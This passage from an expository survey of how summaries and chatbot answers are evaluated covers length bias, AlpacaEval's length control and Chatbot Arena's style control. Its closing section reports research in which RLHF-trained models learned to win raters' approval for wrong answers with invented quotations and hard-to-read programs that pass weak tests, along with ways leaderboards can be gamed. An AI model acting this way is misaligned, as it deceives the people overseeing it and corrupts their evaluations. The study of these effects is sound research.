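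Part of this correlation has a less worrying explanation. Summarizers trained on CNN/Daily Mail copy heavily and seldom contradict the article. Zhang and colleagues' raters judged 94% of BRIO's summaries of these articles faithful, compared with 58% of its summaries of BBC articles. Reading the CNN/Daily Mail articles would therefore seldom have changed a rater's judgment of faithfulness. An equally high correlation on BBC articles would be much more worrying.

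The near-zero correlation between source-based and reference-based ratings is the hardest to interpret because, with only 12 systems, the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4. The correlation within articles is more certain. Noisy ratings can't fully explain it, since source-based and no-source ratings are also noisy, yet their correlation was 0.526.

### A reference as a hidden length limit

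Much of the disagreement seems to be about how long a summary should be. The references average 55 words, and all 12 systems wrote more than that. A rater comparing a 78-word summary with a 55-word reference sees 23 words too many, while a rater comparing it with the article sees more of the article's points. Accordingly, reference-based ratings fell as summaries got longer, with a correlation of −0.550 across systems. The source-based question specified "only" the important points but set no target length.

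The length penalty in the fact scores widens this disagreement. The researchers chose α to make the normalized score unrelated to length, so its low correlation with length results from the formula and is not a finding about good summaries. The plain fact score does rise with length, with a correlation of about 0.76 when calculated from the published averages for the 12 systems.

Source-based ratings and plain fact scores both follow length so closely that they must also correlate with each other, by a rough calculation at 0.35 or more across these systems. The calculation is rough because the fact scores cover 500 articles and the ratings only 100 of them. Longer summaries did contain more of the facts in the reference, so some of the raters' preference for them was a preference for coverage.

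The researchers preferred the normalized score because the other methods are also meant to discourage unnecessary content. That is reasonable if 55 words is the right length, but otherwise the penalty lowers the score for useful coverage as well as padding, much as the regression did for the full bridge summary. GSum matched 44.5% of the reference facts with 78 words and GLOBAL matched 36.4% with 56, but after the penalty they scored 34.9 and 34.1.

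### How much poor references explain

The references were also poor summaries. CNN/Daily Mail references are bullet points that the websites published beside the article, and Zhang and colleagues' raters scored them below most automatic systems. RoSE includes a further comparison, in which raters judged these references alongside GPT-3 and three other systems:

| Summary | Average words | No source (1 to 5) | Source-based (1 to 5) | Reference-based (1 to 5) | Facts matched |
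|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 26.8% |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 36.7% |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 29.5% |
| Reference | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

Raters who had the article liked GPT-3's summaries best and the reference summaries least. If a reference is a bad summary, scoring low on similarity to it is not a serious fault. BART and BRIO also had an advantage in fact matching because they had learned to imitate references like these.

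Brevity alone doesn't explain why people disliked the references. The freelance writers' summaries were about as short as CNN/Daily Mail references, yet crowdworkers gave them 4.26 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.94 for those references. (The writers' average also includes BBC articles.)

Zhang and colleagues found that better references can change a result. On BBC articles, systems' ROUGE scores correlated negatively with human ratings of faithfulness until the researchers replaced the original references with the freelancers' summaries, which made the correlation clearly positive. They didn't repeat the human reference-based ratings with the new references, so it is unknown how much the gap in RoSE would shrink. It would probably not close, because even good writers choose different facts, as NIST's comparisons of human summaries had shown.

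*Revisiting the Gold Standard* defends references as a way to define a specific task, including its length, rather than as the best possible summary. Zhang and colleagues reply that treating references as the truth is too restrictive when even well-paid writers no longer clearly beat the models. They would rather tell raters specifically what the summary will be used for. Both proposals give raters information they lack when asked to judge a summary only against its source.

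Poor references can explain only the disagreement with reference-based scores, not why ratings followed length or why seeing the article changed so little, because neither comparison involved a reference.

### When length predicts preference

The correlation between length and source-based ratings within articles was 0.545 in RoSE, while the correlation in the length check on GPT-3 was at most 0.17. The studies measured different things. RoSE's raters scored 12 similar systems on how well each summary captured the key points, a criterion that favours longer summaries. Goyal and colleagues' raters chose among three very different systems using any criteria they liked, including ease of reading.

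Length predicts ratings well when summaries vary in length but are otherwise alike. It predicts them much less well when one system makes obvious factual errors, as BRIO did on BBC articles, or when the summaries are equally long. Summaries by GPT-3 and BART both averaged 69.5 words in RoSE, so length can't explain GPT-3's 0.24-point lead among raters who saw the article. GPT-3 also led by 0.14 points among raters who hadn't seen the article, so more than half of its lead may come from a general preference for its style. The researchers warn that models trained on human feedback may learn to satisfy such preferences instead of summarizing better.

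### Checking long summaries clause by clause

Long summaries take a lot of work to check, so first impressions probably matter more in judging them. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries averaging at least 150 words and found that 73% reported no human evaluation of the long summaries.

For faithfulness, LongEval recommends splitting the summary into clauses and asking whether the source supports each one. On summaries of science fiction stories, the typical spread between raters was 18.5 points out of 100 when they scored a whole summary and 6.8 when they judged it clause by clause. Some of this improvement would come from averaging many small judgments, and different raters did the two tasks. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. Judging a random half of the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them,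 so raters can save time by judging fewer clauses.

Like fact matching, this method gives raters small, definite questions, but it doesn't need a reference. The score is the share of clauses that the source supports, so a system can't raise it just by writing more. However, the score doesn't measure coverage, so a summary of one supported clause would get full marks.

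## Length in the evaluation of chatbots, 2022 onwards

When developers began training chatbots on human comparisons, they adopted the reward model from the summarization work but mostly dropped its length controls. Controlling for length was difficult partly because nobody could say how long a chatbot's answer should be.

### Why a chat answer has no set length

Someone who requests a summary can set a length limit, but a chatbot has to answer whatever its users type. "When does the Mill Street bridge close?" needs a few words, while "Write to the council objecting to the closure" needs most of a page, so no single limit suits both. The right length also depends on who is asking. A driver who asks why the bridge is closing just wants to hear that it has cracks, while an engineering student may want three paragraphs on what causes them.

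A short answer is also less of a problem in conversation, because a chatbot's user can ask for more. Someone who reads a summary in place of an article never learns what it left out.

OpenAI's 2021 instruction to judge a summary by how well it used its length is also hard to apply to chatbots. Four well-written paragraphs about the bridge use their length well but still waste the time of a person who only wanted the month.

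### What the main papers controlled

Four papers from 2022 and 2023 shaped how developers train chatbots on preferences. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt. Their instructions mentioned avoiding overly long or rambling answers as one way of being helpful, but did not specify a maximum length.

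In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each turn, largely by their own idea of what was helpful. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had people compare Meta's chat models with competing models on about 4,000 prompts.

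In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. In their summarization test, they found that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they added conciseness to its instructions. For chat answers, they asked it only which was more helpful.

The table sets these papers beside the two summarization studies that did adjust for length.

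| Paper | Target length set | Average output length given with the win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 (summaries) | 24 to 48 tokens | Yes | Yes |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | No, only advice against rambling | No | No |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | No | No | No |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | No | No | No |
| *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023 | No, only an instruction to the judge of summaries | No | No |
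| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 (summaries) | No common length | Yes | Yes |

The length adjustment therefore continued to be used in work on summarization. The chat papers relied at most on an instruction to raters, which is the easiest control to apply and the hardest to check afterwards. For example, OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Length is unlikely to explain most of that lead, because GPT-3 often ignored instructions altogether. But without the output lengths, a reader can't repeat the calculation that lowered the 2020 summarizer's preference rate from about 70% to 65%.

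### How much of the gain was longer output

Several teams had noticed that chatbots write more after this kind of training. According to Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, they had largely dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues measured it in three settings, starting each time from a model with 7 billion parameters that had learned only by imitation:

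- WebGPT, 19,600 comparisons by people of long answers to general questions
- Stack, 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred
- RLCD, 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, where a program produced the worse reply by prompting a model to be unhelpful

They sorted the answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each group. Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers are short with an average reward of 1, and 20 are long with an average reward of 3. After training, 20 are short and 80 are long, with the same two averages. The overall average has risen from 1.4 to 2.6, but neither group's average has changed, so the whole gain comes from writing more long answers.

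| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same, with a stronger penalty for drifting | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

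On WebGPT, the only setting with human raters, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The 2% figure is not very reliable, though, because training more than doubled the average length, so few answers from before and after training fell into the same length group. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained models with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The 15.1% in the last row comes from this fairer comparison, which still attributes about 85% of the gain to length. On Stack, the gain depended less on length, perhaps because answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

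The first two rows show a stronger form of the amplification seen in OpenAI's summarization work. People only slightly favored longer WebGPT answers, preferring them in 55.7% of pairs. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learns. It gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores, and where the scores differed widely, the longer answer was usually the preferred one. When the model strongly favored the wrong answer, that answer was usually the longer one. Length is easy to detect, so a few clear examples may be enough for the model to learn it, while the reasons behind the other choices are too subtle or inconsistent to learn.

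### Training on length alone

The researchers then threw out the reward model and trained with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

They set the target length, L, to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They also tried having the starting model write eight answers and keeping the longest, which requires no further training. Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against the starting model.

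| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length formula | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length formula, no penalty for drifting | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

A formula that did not depend on content did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences, but the other results suggest that the judges did not simply count words. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than those from the model trained on the formula, yet it either barely beat the starting model's answers or lost to them. On WebGPT, the formula also nearly matched the learned reward model with answers half as long.

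Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting rules out repetitive filler, so the model has to reach its target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, some of the improvement came from the added description rather than from word count itself. The experiment is strong evidence that the model learned little from these reward models beyond writing longer answers, within reason, but weaker evidence that the resulting answers were no better.

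The win rates in this test come from a simulation with no human participants. Twelve judges built on OpenAI's models compared answers to 500 questions per setting, and the researchers warn that these judges may themselves favour longer answers.

Attempts to stop answers from getting longer during training had mixed results. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. Judges chose the shorter answers over the standard ones 49% of the time, so the extra 100 or so tokens had made almost no difference to their preferences. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail in two of the three settings.

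No method worked on every dataset. Balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked well on Stack. The model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, fewer than at the start of training, and beat the standard version's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, and on RLCD its scores still correlated with length (0.62).

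### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

Developers who can't fix the training data can still correct for length in the evaluation. AlpacaEval is a cheap test in which a chatbot answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data had a similar preference for long answers. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, developers could exploit this preference.

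*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* describes a version with a regression like the one OpenAI had used for summaries. It estimates the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer to a given instruction:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ

The first term is the difference in strength between the chatbot m and the baseline b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. Tanh levels off, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and one of three as 0.995. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ values allow one model to perform better on difficult instructions than another.

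The adjusted win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions, calculated without the length term. Dropping this term treats every answer as if it were exactly as long as the baseline's, while leaving the chatbot's strength and the mix of instructions unchanged.

This regression, unlike the one for Reddit summaries, has a separate coefficient φ for each chatbot, so those that gain more from extra words get a larger correction.

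Some of the changes were large. Lengths here are in characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |

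A small open model with long answers ranked ahead of Claude 3 Opus before the adjustment and was ten points behind it afterwards. The models that fell furthest were open ones trained on preferences, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had benefited, intentionally or not, from the judge's bias toward long answers.

The length of the baseline's answers has become a target, much as the length of references had for news summaries. The 40.4% for Claude 3 Opus estimates how it would do if its answers were about 50% longer than those it wrote. The paper lists this as a simplifying assumption. GPT-4 Turbo's usual length is not obviously right for any of the 805 instructions.

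### What the adjustment fixed in AlpacaEval

To test the adjustment, the researchers told models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: normal | Raw: detailed | Adjusted: concise | Adjusted: normal | Adjusted: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
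| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points before the regression adjusted for length, and by 10 points after. For Mixtral, the effect disappeared after the adjustment. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from being told to give detail, down from 15. The regression may have missed part of the length bias for Claude 2.1, or the detailed answers may have been better. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because an instruction to be concise changes an answer's content as well as its length.

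The adjustment also made a new kind of cheating possible. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would do well at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the adjustment raised a raw win rate of 3.7% to 25.9%. They then constrained φ mildly, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first and to length second, which lowered the figure to 12.2%. The trick exploits the weakness that affected the news summaries in 2020, where the regression had to estimate results at lengths for which it had little data.

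The best-known result is a closer match with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. Across 38 models, the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's use of "significantly" suggests, since its own test gives p = 0.07.

AlpacaEval's judge is a language model, and the Arena votes it was compared with were not adjusted for length. If removing the effect of length from the model's judgments brings them closer to those votes, length probably influenced the model more than it influenced people. People may still have been influenced too, and the researchers treat the Arena only as a "silver standard" that may reward surface features. A judge that ignored length entirely might match the votes less well than one with a small length bias.

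Agreement with votes is also a limited goal. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found no correlation between the preferences of judge models and more concrete measures of alignment.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In the summer of 2024, users of Chatbot Arena were puzzled that the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. On the Arena, a person types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count. This prevents voters from favouring a brand, but they can still see which answer is longer and more neatly laid out.

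The site's operators, then called LMSYS, responded in August 2024 with LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method is set out by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The Arena already ranked models with a Bradley-Terry model, a regression of the same kind that contains only the models' strengths (β). Li and colleagues added terms for style:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

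P is the probability that answer A wins. The four z values compare the answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. For length, with n tokens in each answer, the comparison starts from:

z₁ = (n_A − n_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. Suppose that A has 600 tokens and B has 200, so z₁ is 0.5, and that γ₁ is also 0.5. Length then adds 0.25 to the left side, and the longer answer would win about 56% of votes if the two models were equally strong. If it wins at that rate, the regression gives the models the same strength.

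With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with the latest version of GPT-4o for first place, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Li and colleagues found that length was by far the most important of the four features.

Unlike *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the Arena uses one set of coefficients γ for all models. This is simpler and harder to manipulate, because one developer's odd answers have little influence on a coefficient estimated from everyone's votes. But it brings back the assumption that extra words help every model equally.

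### From an extra column to the default ranking

At first the adjusted ranking was an optional view. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face from early 2025 shows it as a second column. A preview of Grok 3 shared first place in the main ranking but came third in the adjusted one.

Style control seems to have become the default by August 2025. That month, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company switched its ranking of search-based chatbots back to "ordinary Bradley-Terry", which implies that this ranking had used style control by default. The site, now called Arena, still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent listing, labels the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in October 2026.

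Arena made this exception because it had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it wanted to study the difference first. A length coefficient therefore depends on what people are asking for and is not a fixed property of human raters. A single coefficient for all text chat presumably averages over requests as different as looking up a date and drafting a letter to the council.

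Arena has since used the same kind of correction for other influences on votes. In 2025 it added an optional control for sentiment, meaning how positive an answer sounds. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ongoing conversation. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. It added a regression term for each effect.

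### A second leaderboard with the same pattern

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes similar effects in a different group of users. Its leaderboard is based on comparisons that registered users occasionally see while chatting with a model of their choice. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw figures, so part of the difference may reflect which models write long answers and which questions call for them.

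Scale AI ranked the models without any control, with each control separately, and with all three together:

| Model | No control | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

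Which model ranks first depends on the controls in the regression. Both Gemini models wrote long answers and fell in the ranking when the regression controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text without headings or lists, and it rose four places when the regression controlled for formatting.

Oddly, users seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they read the delay as a sign of careful thought, but allows that an unmeasured factor may explain the preference. Longer answers also usually take longer to load, so a regression has trouble separating the effects of length and loading time. This may be why Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) fell five places when the ranking controlled for loading time alone, but only one with all three controls.

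### Cause and correlation

The two main adjustments use nearly the same mathematics but describe length in different causal terms. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* treats length as an undesirable "mediator", a step between the model and the judge's preference. The model writes long answers, and the judge prefers them because they are long. The paper aims to remove this effect and keep the direct effect of the model's quality, which it argues a simple regression can estimate reasonably well.

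Li and colleagues call length a "confounder", something that distorts the comparison between models. They describe their analysis as observational, and the main danger they name is that longer answers may also be better. Their example is a question that takes several steps of reasoning. An answer that works through the steps will be longer and is more likely to be right, so some votes that the regression attributes to length were votes for a correct answer. The same objection applied to OpenAI's length adjustment for summaries.

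Length may be a bigger problem in chat than in summarization. The Reddit summaries all had the same purpose and a narrow range of lengths, so an extra fact was worth roughly the same in each. On Chatbot Arena, an extra 300 tokens may be a worked solution in one answer and an unwanted list of tips in another.

Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to separate the two by running randomized trials, in which the length of an answer is set at random rather than by the model. Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 lists no such trial.

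An adjusted score estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as its rival's, but users get answers at the length the model chose. Choosing that length well is part of a chatbot's job, as when a model answers the question about the bridge with "In March" but writes the council a full page. Neither adjustment would measure this skill directly, even if it estimated the length effect perfectly. The adjustments also don't correct for voters who overlook factual errors, since a wrong answer can be exactly as long as a right one.

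The adjusted ranking is usually the better one for research on a model's abilities, because a developer can't raise a model's position in it just by making answers longer. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use has reason to look at the unadjusted ranking and the average length of the answers as well. If a model ranks differently in the two, voters are favoring or penalizing the length or layout of its answers, and the user can decide whether they share that preference.

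## Fluent but wrong answers in the evaluation of chatbots, 2022 onwards

While translation researchers went back to professional raters who mark each error, chatbot developers mostly went on asking people which answer they preferred.

### A reader who doesn't know the answer

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer, so they are much like the patient who can't read the German leaflet. Suppose a user asks why the Mill Street bridge is closing and the chatbot replies, "A lorry damaged its supports." The reply is fluent and believable, and nothing in it shows that the real reason is cracks found by inspectors.

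Unlike translations, most chat answers have no source text that settles what they should say, so a rater must decide what a complete answer would contain before marking an omission. But checking a chat answer doesn't require knowing a foreign language. A rater could find the real reason for the closure on the council's website, and a programmer can run the code a chatbot writes. A chat rater can therefore check more than a monolingual reader of translations can, but has to find the evidence first.

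Some requests do come with a source, such as "summarize this report". For those, faithfulness means the same as it did in summarization research.

### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by further training GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

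Seventy-one Mechanical Turk workers compared answers from an imitation model and ChatGPT to 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties, so it is evidence of rough parity at most. It would also be 70% if workers had called 40% of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly between the two models.

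On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the models were far apart. The LLaMA models in this table have 13 billion parameters.

| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 20 |
| LLaMA, trained on ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA, trained on 6,000 factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

Training on general conversations taught the model ChatGPT's style but made it less accurate. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did too 81% of the time, up from 13% before the training. GPT-4 judged 98% of the model's answers authoritative in tone, up from 57%. In one published example, ChatGPT and the model both compare two machine-learning methods in an introduction, a list and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the model's is entirely wrong.

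The evidence that raters overlooked errors is indirect, because they didn't rate answers to the test questions. The imitation model may have made fewer mistakes on the 255 prompts than on Natural Questions. Counting the errors in the answers that raters saw would settle this.

The workers gave a single judgment of overall quality and had no reference answer. The Linguistic Data Consortium had asked its monolingual raters about adequacy separately and given them a human translation for comparison. Gudibande and colleagues recommend a different remedy, hiring subject experts and writing harder prompts.

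### Factual errors compared with brevity and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying length, factual errors and quality of English, and corrected the results by hand. They knew which answers were wrong because they had introduced the errors deliberately. Long answers had about 100 words and short ones about 50.

For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. Another answer gives sound advice in bad English, such as "get with plenty sleep".

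The researchers recruited 377 Mechanical Turk workers, who had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Twenty "experts", all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons and took about two minutes over each. GPT-4 also acted as a judge. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which everyone starts at the same rating, here about 1,000. If one kind of answer is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half, is:

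expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Kind of answer | Workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Correct, long, spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Correct, long, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

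In the workers' ratings, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding several major factual errors lowered it by only 66. By the formula, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. By the experts' ratings, the short correct answer would win 69% of the time. The experts' figures are less precise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

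Wu and Aji summarize their result as a preference for answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones. The workers had this preference, though they rated answers with major errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones. The experts did not share it and rated the ungrammatical answers 216 points above those with major errors.

The workers' problem can't have been lack of knowledge alone. Few people need to look up whether ten cups of coffee a day relieves stress, so some workers probably read too quickly or didn't think it was their job to check. The experts had the same instructions and also had no reference answers, but they may have taken more time.

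### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji then asked judges to compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. They took this safeguard from translation evaluation, citing its separate scores for fluency and adequacy and MQM's categories of error.

GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones on overall quality, but 165 points below them on accuracy.

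A separate question about accuracy is of little use if raters don't check the facts, and it didn't help the workers. They rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors at 955, a difference of 8 points, compared with 33 for overall quality. The experts' ratings of the same two kinds of answer differed by 253 points.

The separate scores weren't independent of each other, either. Long correct answers and long answers with major errors were both meant to be in good English, yet GPT-4 rated their language at 1415 and 995. It was asked about language separately, so it wasn't repeating an accuracy score it had just given. The experts' language ratings differed by only 99 points. This looks like the halo effect that worried ARPA's organisers in 1994, but with meaning affecting the language score rather than language affecting the meaning score. Part of the difference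 may be legitimate, because Wu and Aji's definition of language included clarity and coherence, and a wrong answer such as the advice about Floga is not very coherent.

### Confident wording

Readers can also miss a false statement because it is worded confidently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, with more precautions than most chatbot evaluations take. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained several kinds of error, answering yes or no for each kind. A different group rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, so these ratings could not be influenced by having just listed the errors. The tasks were summarizing news, describing products and answering "how to" questions.

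In a first experiment with 900 outputs and ten kinds of error, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and unfaithfulness to the request lowered it much less. Raters may not have minded these errors, or they may have missed them.

In the second experiment, on 1,500 outputs, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way. They checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

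The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction, but the comparison excludes them, so they don't explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are an imperfect standard because they designed the experiment.

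Raters also missed unfaithful statements, and did so more often when the answer was assertive. Requests for summaries included the source text, so having the source at hand did not remove the bias. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and let it guide their search for errors. Their attention check, in which they showed raters an answer that belonged to a different request, supports this. Raters rightly called the answer irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

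This study did not use trained raters or require raters to point to the error. The researchers suggest using a selected group of trained and well-motivated annotators, roughly as OpenAI had done for summaries in 2020.

A bias towards confident wording matters more once developers train models on the ratings. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. Llama 2, which Meta trained with a reward model, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

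### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training OpenAI had used for its summarizers, affects raters. Some models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice, while others wrote short programs. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare how often people approved an output with how often it was correct.

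For the passages, 35 raters with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments. The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments and once with one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
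|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier problems can't explain the rise. After training, the models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen quotations and with more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that raters wrote.

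These raters had the source, a single clear question about correctness and a reason to get it right, but too little time. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. They had to rely partly on the model's account of the passage, much as a reader who doesn't know German relies on the translation.

It is less certain whether ordinary training causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the reward model for the question-answering task did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage. According to GPT-4o, this was not enough to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. The model therefore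 had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead.

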